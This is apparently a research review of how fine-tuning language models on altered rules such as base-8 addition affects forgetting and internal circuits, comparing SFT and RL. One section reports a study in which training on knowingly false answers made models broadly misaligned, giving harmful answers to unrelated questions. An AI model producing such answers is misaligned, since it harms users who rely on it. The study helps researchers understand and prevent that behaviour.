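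As an invented example, suppose the original model answers "4+6=" with 10 in 99% of cases and 12 in 1%, and training reverses these figures. The divergence is $0.98\ln 99$, or about 4.5. If the prompt states base 8, the original model might already answer 12 in 80% of cases and 10 in 20%. Training it to answer 12 in 99% of cases then gives a divergence of only 0.43. When the prompt doesn't state the rule, training therefore has to change the model's answers to the training prompts much more.

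*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that this divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets about other tasks. A developer could therefore estimate forgetting without data from the old tasks.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. SFT and RL used the same prompts. The SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Because a low learning rate can make either method appear to cause little forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and forgetting. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common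 sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

As the model improved on the new task, its scores on the old benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. In a further test on the chemistry questions, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Why RL moved the model less

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment they could repeat hundreds of times. A simple network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. It could label a digit even by answering with any even digit. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

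In this task, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all acceptable answers for a picture of a 4. The original network had learned to spread its probability over them all. RL rewards all five, so the network can keep that spread. One of the SFT data sets labelled every even digit 0, which forced the network to move nearly all its probability for even digits to 0.

A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

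Several controls suggest that the target answers matter more than the algorithm:

- When the researchers chose the SFT labels to keep the small network as close as possible to its original outputs, it forgot less than with RL.
- SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off.
- On the chemistry questions, a version of RL that learned only from its correct answers did about as well as GRPO. An offline method that also trained on wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. The protection therefore seems to come from training on the model's own outputs, not from learning what to avoid.

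Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the successful policy closest to the original. They measure closeness by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, but the measure that best predicted forgetting was $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. Real networks also don't meet all the proof's conditions.

This explanation suggests that RL would offer little protection when the altered rule is unstated and the model gives only a bare answer. If the only acceptable answer to "4+6=" is 12, any method that succeeds must move nearly all the probability from 10 to 12. RL can stay closer to the original model when the model writes out its reasoning, because many texts can lead to 12. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks, and ordinary addition is much more similar to altered addition than a common-sense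 question is.

### Mathematics training and other abilities

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar difference when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT solutions came from Qwen3-32B, with its extended reasoning mode on or off, while RL used only the final answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

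| Test | Before training | SFT, extended reasoning on | SFT, extended reasoning off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

After SFT, the model kept only about 60% of its score on IFEval, which tests instructions such as a required format or length. The drift in its outputs fits the explanation in *RL's Razor*. For SFT with extended reasoning off, the KL divergence was 0.372 on mathematics problems and 0.283 on IFEval prompts, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for RL.

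Some of the loss probably comes from answer format. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program couldn't read most of the answers. In one example, Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The SFT model's response was full of words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suit a mathematics problem better than an email.

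A model can appear to have forgotten a skill because of how it was tested. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on models trained to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions appeared to lose 3 points on common sense, but the loss came from how the test elicited the answers. Anyone measuring ordinary addition after altered-rule training should check whether the model gave the wrong sum or wrote the right one in an unexpected form.

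The source of the SFT data matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT got worse on many more tests than Qwen3-14B-Base, which comes from the same family as the teacher. On one difficult science benchmark, the Qwen model trained with SFT even scored higher than the RL models.

### RL doesn't always protect old abilities

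Two other studies partly support the link between drift and forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that RL preserved more of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's earlier abilities than SFT did when the model was trained to answer science questions. However, the model learned the new task more slowly with RL, and KL divergence didn't fully predict the forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reasoning models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions when trained further with RL.

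*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the KL link directly. On one data set, models that drifted further forgot more, as expected, but on another, greater drift often went with less forgetting. Each correlation used only six trained models, so these results are weak evidence either way. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the KL link, so its proofs don't test it.

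Jin and colleagues provide the clearest examples of harm from RL. They ran GRPO on Qwen in the card game, starting from different SFT checkpoints, and measured accuracy when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points when GRPO started from any checkpoint between 400 and 1100, but fell by 3 to 9 points when it started from any checkpoint between 1200 and 1600. With 234 test hands, any one of these differences could be chance, but the shift from gains to losses is consistent across checkpoints.

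They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning. Its average on six general benchmarks fell from 55.3% to 51.1% after SFT and recovered to 54.6% after RL. The 55.3% appears to be the original model's average, since the scores behind it match that model's wherever the paper gives both.

The same model did much worse after RL without SFT. After 400 steps, its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 34% to 15%, and its score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5% to 6.5%. Its mathematics scores rose by only 1 to 5 points. GPQA questions have four choices, so guessing would score about 25%, and 15% again suggests unreadable answers. Jin and colleagues attribute the declines to the model's lack of skill at the task, which gave RL a poor signal to learn from. But Huan and colleagues also ran RL without SFT and saw no such damage, so the damage must depend on details of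 the model and training.

### Mixing in ordinary examples

An obvious remedy is to include ordinary problems in the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this mathematically for a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT examples show the old behaviour, the best fit to the data gives that behaviour weight $\lambda$, so its weight is zero when all the examples are new.

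Mixing in ordinary examples would work poorly if the prompt doesn't state which rule applies. If 20% of the examples answer "4+6=" with 10 and the rest answer 12, the model that best fits the data answers 10 a fifth of the time, at random. Adding more ordinary examples would preserve the ordinary task only by making the model follow the altered rule less often.

When the prompt states the rule, the model can tell which answer applies, so one training mixture can teach both the ordinary and altered rules. Lin and colleagues varied the card values in training and stated them in the prompt, and accuracy under the rule of 10 rose by 17 points for Qwen and 11 for Llama. On Sokoban, varying the names lowered performance by at most 7 points.

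### Penalties on drift

Another remedy is to penalise drift, as Lin and colleagues did. For SFT on cards, they minimised one of two losses:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{SFT}}+\alpha\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2.$$

The first penalises changes in the model's outputs. The second, an L2 penalty, penalises the sum of the squared changes in its weights. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens either penalty. The table gives the percentage of hands solved under the trained rule and with the values 11, 12 and 13.

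| Penalty | Llama, all 10 | Llama, 11, 12, 13 | Qwen, all 10 | Qwen, 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 0 | 61 | 6 |
| KL, $\alpha=0.05$ | 66 | 1 | 61 | 5 |
| KL, $\alpha=0.1$ | 65 | 0 | 57 | 5 |
| KL, $\alpha=0.5$ | 10 | 1 | 29 | 3 |
| L2, $\alpha=0.01$ | 56 | 4 | 42 | 9 |
| L2, $\alpha=0.05$ | 34 | 8 | 24 | 10 |
| L2, $\alpha=0.1$ | 23 | 6 | 17 | 6 |
| L2, $\alpha=0.5$ | 15 | 6 | 10 | 5 |

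On cards, these penalties did more harm than good. The KL penalty did not improve results on the held-out values, and its strongest version largely stopped the models from learning the trained rule. The L2 penalty's largest gain on the held-out values was 8 points, and it came with a 37-point loss under the trained rule. On Sokoban, the L2 penalty helped Llama with renamed moves and caused a smaller loss. The Sokoban results for the two weaker KL penalties are hard to use because they are identical for Llama and Qwen in every column, which is probably a copying mistake.

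The sudden drop at $\alpha=0.5$ makes sense if the penalty and the data push the model toward different answers. For example, if the model that originally answers "4+6=" with 12 in 1% of cases is trained to answer 12 with a KL penalty, the probability of 12 that minimises the total loss is 99.6% at $\alpha=0.1$. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is only about 45%, and 10 is again the most likely answer. When the prompt doesn't state the altered rule, a penalty on the training prompts can't preserve the ordinary answer without undoing what the model is supposed to learn.

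When the training prompts state the rule, such as base 8, a penalty measured on them doesn't directly protect ordinary sums. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in RL, where such penalties are common, they prevent forgetting only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones. Measuring the penalty on old prompts gives a firmer guarantee, but the developer then needs ordinary problems, as with mixing.

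Jin and colleagues tried a more selective restriction. In each chosen weight matrix, they blocked changes along the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. Late in SFT on cards, between checkpoints 800 and 1200, average held-out accuracy was 8.5% with this protection and 5.7% without it. Average accuracy under the trained rule was also slightly higher, at 71% compared with 69%, although the protected model learned more slowly at first. The gain is small, and the researchers describe the method as preliminary.

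### Training on answers the model believes are false

Altered-rule training might also change how a model behaves on topics unrelated to the rule. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied a related risk in *Knowingly Wrong* and found that training on harmless but false answers can make a model broadly misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions.

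The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B with SFT on wrong answers about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. Another model graded how wrong each answer was, and they sorted the answers into five levels. A mathematics answer might contain one slip at the mildest level, while its reasoning was nonsense at the worst. As a control, they trained copies of the model on correct answers.

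In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment correlated strongly with the original model's confidence that the training answers were false. The models kept most of their general knowledge, though they lost some after training on trivia, and they followed instructions somewhat less well after training on cooking.

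The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answer a higher probability. Training had replaced what the models wrote without erasing the correct answer, so testing default retention in only one format could badly overstate the loss.

Disbelief may not be the only cause, because the worst answers were also absurd. One mild trivia answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one of the worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. A model trained on absurd answers might learn to be careless or to mock the user.

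A second experiment used less absurd data. The researchers took 12 facts the model knew, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and produced three sets of answers for each. One set gave the true fact. Another came from a model told to assert a false version without admitting it was false. The third came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the trained model got only questions and answers.

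Models trained on the true answers were no more misaligned than the original model. Among models trained to assert a false fact, those that still represented the true fact more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one of the two sets of test questions. The coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 or all 12 of the facts, depending on the test. The paper reports general abilities for two of the facts. For these, knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the original model's, but instruction-following scores were 5 to 8 points lower than those of the copy trained on the true fact. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of the false data.

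An altered rule without a label resembles this training, because "4+6=12" contradicts the ordinary arithmetic the model has learned. But an altered rule is consistent, and the results for the coherent story suggest that consistency may reduce the harm. Stating the rule should help more, because "In base 8, 4+6=12" is true and doesn't contradict that arithmetic.

Nobody has tested this prediction directly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues always removed the instructions before training, and they leave open whether known remedies work when false information causes the misalignment. They also cite evidence that, after some remedies, misalignment disappears on general tests but persists on prompts that resemble the training data. A test of training with the altered rules stated would therefore need unrelated questions that mention base 8 as well as ones that don't.

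## What changes inside the model when it follows an altered rule?

A model that answers 7 to 3+3 under an altered rule may have learned a new procedure, or it may be using the correction shortcut. When a model picks up a rule from examples in the prompt, the evidence suggests that it uses the shortcut, still adding normally and then changing the answer late in the computation. Fine-tuning on small controlled tasks often has a similar effect. But nobody appears to have compared a pretrained language model's circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour, before and after fine-tuning on an altered rule.

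Researchers use several methods to look inside a model, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a simple classifier to read a value, such as a carry, from the model's internal state | The information is present, but the model may not use it |
| Ablation | Disables a component | The behaviour depends on the component |
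| Patching | Copies part of the internal state from one prompt's run into another's | That part carries a difference between the two prompts |
| Feature comparison | Looks for patterns of activity that two models share or that only one has | The models differ, but the difference may not affect their answers |

### Off-by-one addition

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models lists such as 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?, where the pattern calls for 7. The models had to infer the rule from the examples in the prompt (in-context learning), without fine-tuning. All six models could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. The correct answer never appeared among the examples' answers, so the models couldn't copy it.

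The researchers then looked for the source of the "+1" in Gemma-2 9B. They concentrated on its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Gemma-2 9B has 672 of them, 16 in each of 42 layers. The method, path patching, works as follows:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the altered prompt (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=).
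3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one head's output with the saved one. Let this change reach only a chosen target, such as the model's final output.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from 7 back towards 6.

Let $D$ be the model's raw score for 6 minus its raw score for 7. The effect of the replacement is

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{ordinary}}-D_{\text{altered}}},$$

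which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model returns fully to ordinary addition. One head in layer 39 had a share of 27% on its own. After finding the heads that affect the output directly, Ye and colleagues made those heads the target and searched for earlier heads that feed them. They ended up with 18 heads in three groups:

- **Eight previous-token heads** act at the answer in each example. After "1+1=", the model has presumably worked out 2, but the next token is 3. These heads draw on the "=" just before the answer and seem to register the mismatch.
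- **Six function-induction heads** act at the last "=". They collect information from the example answers and pass on the "+1".
- **Four consolidation heads** sit in the last two layers. Their role is less clear, since their combined effect works against the "+1".

The first two groups resemble a known copying mechanism called induction heads. If a text contains "Llama 0" and later "Llama" again, induction heads make "0" more likely to follow. In off-by-one addition, the model copies an operation instead of a token.

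The operation is split across several heads. To see what each one contributes, the researchers added its output to an unrelated prompt, "2=2, 3=", which the model normally completes with 3. For an input $x$, one head made $x+1$ more likely, another made $x$ less likely, and a third made all digits above $x$ more likely. Together, the six function-induction heads and three weaker ones changed the answer from $x$ to $x+1$.

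Disabling the six heads cut off-by-one accuracy from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads made little difference. The researchers first disabled the heads by replacing their outputs with those from the ordinary prompt. The replacements might have supplied the ordinary answer, but setting the outputs to zero gave the same result. So the model must still work out that 3+3 is 6, and these heads are needed to change it to 7.

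The 18 heads account for only part of the mechanism. $D$ averaged 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on altered ones. When the researchers knocked out the heads outside the circuit, $D$ averaged 0.56 on altered prompts. That recovers 78% of the difference, but the value is still positive, so the model still slightly preferred 6. Adding six more heads to the circuit raised the figure to 89%, just enough for the model to favour 7. One of the function-induction heads is also in layer 25, before the earliest previous-token head in layer 29, so some other component must supply its input.

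Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, but Llama-3 has only three function-induction heads. In Llama-2, the combined effect of the function-induction heads is closer to adding 2 than adding 1, which may be why that model got only 6% of single-digit problems right.

### The same heads in other tasks

The researchers then disabled the same six heads in Gemma-2 on four other kinds of task: adding a different offset, giving the letter after the correct one in multiple-choice questions, encoding single letters with a Caesar cipher, and adding in bases 6 to 9. Accuracy fell on every altered task the model could already do, and the model tended to return to the default answer. It still answered 12% of the shifted multiple-choice questions correctly and encoded 36% of the letters correctly with a shift of 2. Also disabling the three weaker heads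 brought both accuracies close to zero.

The first three tasks only require adding an offset, apart from wrapping round at the end of the alphabet. For addition in another base, whether to add the offset depends on the digits. Ye and colleagues used only sums with two-digit answers, so the tens column never carries. By the carry formula, the base-$b$ answer is then the decimal answer plus $10-b$ if the units digits total at least $b$, and the same as the decimal answer otherwise.

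To see whether Gemma-2 had learned this condition in base 8, they gave it 100 prompts of each kind below, with 32 worked examples in each prompt.

| Units digits add to | Example in base 8 | Correction to the decimal answer | Changed the right digits | Left the decimal answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16=76 | None | 93% | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35=50 | Add 2 | 16% | 68% |
| 10 or more | 25+16=43 | Add 2 | 14% | 83% |

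The 93% in the first row is weak evidence that Gemma-2 can add in base 8, because decimal addition gives the same answers to those problems. If the test sums were drawn evenly from all those with two-digit answers, a model could ignore the examples, add in decimal and still score about 64%. When the decimal answer needed correcting, Gemma-2 usually didn't correct it. With the six heads disabled, it changed no digits in any of the 300 problems, so the little it did in base 8 was done by correcting the decimal answer.

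This is the most direct evidence that a model can use the correction shortcut, but it comes from a 2024 model that answered without written steps and had to infer the rule. A model fine-tuned to carry in base 9 might work quite differently.

A small training experiment in the same paper shows that accuracy on a held-out rule can be misleading. The researchers trained three-layer transformers from scratch on lists of worked sums. Half of the lists used ordinary addition and half off-by-two addition. The models scored only 16% on ordinary sums and 11% on off-by-two sums, but 76% on off-by-one sums, which were not in the training data. They had apparently averaged the two rules instead of identifying which one the examples followed.

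### Fine-tuning as a thin layer over old abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning replaces an old ability or adds something on top of it. They trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A model could therefore learn to count b, or keep counting a and add 1.

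Models that had barely practised counting b before fine-tuning used the shortcut and were right only on strings where the pattern held. Models with more practice learned to count b properly, provided that some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. Whether fine-tuning produces a proper procedure or a correction may therefore depend on what the model learned in pretraining. If so, models should be more likely to learn a proper procedure for base 8 than for base 11, which is much rarer in text.

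Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper". In models that had taken the shortcut, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new skill. The researchers chose these neurons because removing them helped the models count a's, but so few neurons are unlikely to have replaced a whole counting procedure. Using probes, the researchers could also still recover the number of a's from the models' internal states.

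Further training also restored the original skill. Models that had practised counting b beforehand relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, only modestly fewer than the 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had first learned to count b.

The wrapper was easiest to remove when fine-tuning used a low learning rate, one hundredth of the pretraining rate. At one tenth, the models that took the shortcut lost some of the information about a. So gentle fine-tuning commonly produces a removable wrapper, but fine-tuning doesn't always do so.

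The researchers also trained models to write children's stories with plot twists and then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. After thirty steps of retraining, 44% to 88% of stories had twists, compared with 31% for a model that had never learned to write them. This is limited support because in four of the six versions, fine-tuning had still left twists in 31% to 69% of stories. In the other two, fine-tuning had cut twists to 12% of stories, and retraining raised them to 44% and 56%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each figure comes from only 16 stories, so those two results could be chance. The training loss is better evidence because it fell much faster in the fine-tuned models than in the comparison models.

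*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on new facts shifts the representations of all the old ones in a common direction, which hides them. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained language model. But continued training also slowly eroded individual facts, and that damage was lasting. If skills behave like facts, a model that stops giving decimal answers after base-9 training may still be able to add in decimal, but longer training could make the loss permanent.

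### Rules stored as a single direction

A small set of weights can hold a learned rule, even in a larger model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the inputs and outputs of functions such as $3x+2$, each given a meaningless name. They trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, in a single layer. They then tested whether the model could describe the function in words or code.

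The adapter added nearly the same vector, apart from its size and sign, to the model's internal state at every token the researchers examined. A fixed vector extracted from the adapter reproduced part of its effect. When the researchers trained such a vector directly and added it wherever the function's name appeared, it worked as well as the adapter or better. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the function and that the vector steers the model toward it.

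This explanation is harder to apply to altered addition because, as with "vantril", there was no default to override, and a fixed vector can point only to something the model already represents. Repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors for the same function, so finding one doesn't identify a unique place where the model stores the rule.

### New components or new connections?

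Findings differ on how much ordinary fine-tuning changes a circuit. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, or keeping track of what a text says about particular objects. The original model's circuit remained in all three fine-tuned models and did the same job, with some extra components.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this holds because the original model could already do the task. They fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly, including addition and evaluating functions of the form $mx+b$. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components did. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, which fits the layer-freezing result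 of Chen and colleagues.

The ratio of two to three probably overstates the contrast. A component stays in a circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so components will look more stable than connections almost by definition. The disagreement still matters for altered rules, because fine-tuning may mostly strengthen an existing circuit in a model that can already add in base 8, but may need to reorganise one in a model that can't add in base 11.

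### Two rule sets in one network

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) comes closest to showing how one network handles a familiar rule and an altered version of it. In the board game Othello, a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs flips all of them. In the altered game, the player flips only the two at the ends. The researchers trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on lists of moves from both games, without labels showing which game each list came from. The same opening moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards.

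The network used one shared model of the board for both games. The researchers could alter its representation of the board in one game using directions found in the other, almost as well as with directions found in the same game. It handled the conflict between the rules in a small circuit in layers 4 and 5, which was most active for squares where the two games differ.

A test of the circuit used openings that were legal in both games and measured the network's probabilities for next moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal in ordinary Othello received 48% of the total probability for these moves. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and steering it the other way lowered it to 1%. Steering a different head in the same layer had no effect.

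When the researchers disabled the circuit, the total probability of legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. The probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this increase, because most moves don't depend on which rule applies.

In a third game, players remove trapped discs from the board, which is a much larger change to the rules. Its games soon become distinguishable from ordinary Othello, and when a list of moves was legal in both, the network treated it as ordinary Othello from the early layers on. Steering layer 5 no longer had any effect, but steering layers 2 and 3 did. So the same kind of network can handle two altered rules differently, depending on how far they are from the default.

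These networks learned both games from the start, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when fine-tuning adds the second rule later. It also had no held-out game.

### What SFT and RL change

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL on the same 47,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues used. The SFT solutions came from a larger model, and RL used GRPO. To compare the models, the paper used a sparse crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe the internal states of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model. A feature is specific to the SFT model if its vector is large for that model and close to zero for the others.

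Most features were shared, but SFT added many that were specific to it, and these appeared early and stayed. RL added fewer, and the most distinctive ones kept changing during training. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports a related difference in attention heads, with SFT disrupting more of the original model's circuits than RL.

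Part of the contrast between SFT and RL may come from the learning rate, which Shi and colleagues set 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Jain and colleagues found that a higher learning rate alone can do more damage to old abilities.

Next, they looked for features that explain why RL on mathematics helps with other subjects. They collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the original model got wrong, and kept the features that were more active in the RL model across all five subject tests. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. They then set these features to zero in the RL model and to a high fixed value in the original model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. They did not use the last two tests to choose the features.

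| Test | Qwen3-4B after RL, features off | Original Qwen3-4B, features raised | Qwen2.5-7B after RL, features off | Original Qwen2.5-7B, features raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
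| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

These effects are less impressive than they look, because the researchers measured them only on questions that the RL model got right and the original got wrong. The RL model therefore starts at 100% and can only get worse, while the original starts at 0% and can only improve. All seven tests are multiple choice, and PIQA has only two options, so changing a wrong answer there always makes it right. Interfering with unrelated features might also produce gains. The paper reports no control with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the features it tested.

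The features might also affect how the model handles multiple-choice questions rather than how it reasons. The original Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which is no better than guessing among the five options. All the training used ordinary mathematics, so the study can't show whether the same features help a model follow an altered rule.

### Reading a carry is not the same as controlling it

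For number bases, the carry would be the most useful thing to find inside a model. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for it in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct during decimal addition. Dalton could decode the carries with probes about equally well after SFT and after the later RL stage. But when Dalton tried to switch a carry on or off by swapping part of the internal state between problems, the model gave the predicted answer in only 1.6% of cases after SFT and 12.5% after RL. A different swapping method failed in all 64 attempts.

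The clearer difference was in the written reasoning. When Dalton gave each version of the model another version's written reasoning, all of them answered more accurately with the RL model's text. RL may therefore have improved the steps the model writes more than its internal representation of a carry. If the same is true of base 9, a study of internal carries alone could miss most of what training changed.

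### Equal accuracy, different circuits

Components that matter in one model may not matter in another. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) identified attention heads that became active after training on reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, these heads were mostly in the middle and later layers of a Qwen model but in the early and middle layers of a Llama model. Disabling such heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model lowered its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling the corresponding heads raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

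Different circuits can also affect how quickly a model learns the next rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), small networks learned to add modulo a fixed number. Depending on the method used to update its weights, a network either concentrated the computation in a few neurons or spread it over many. When fine-tuned on subtraction, the concentrated network needed 640 passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy, and the spread-out one needed 1,540. A network trained from scratch needed 1,410. On another operation, all the pretrained networks took 1,800 to 2,020 passes, compared with 1,200 from scratch, so having learned addition slowed them down whichever circuit they used.
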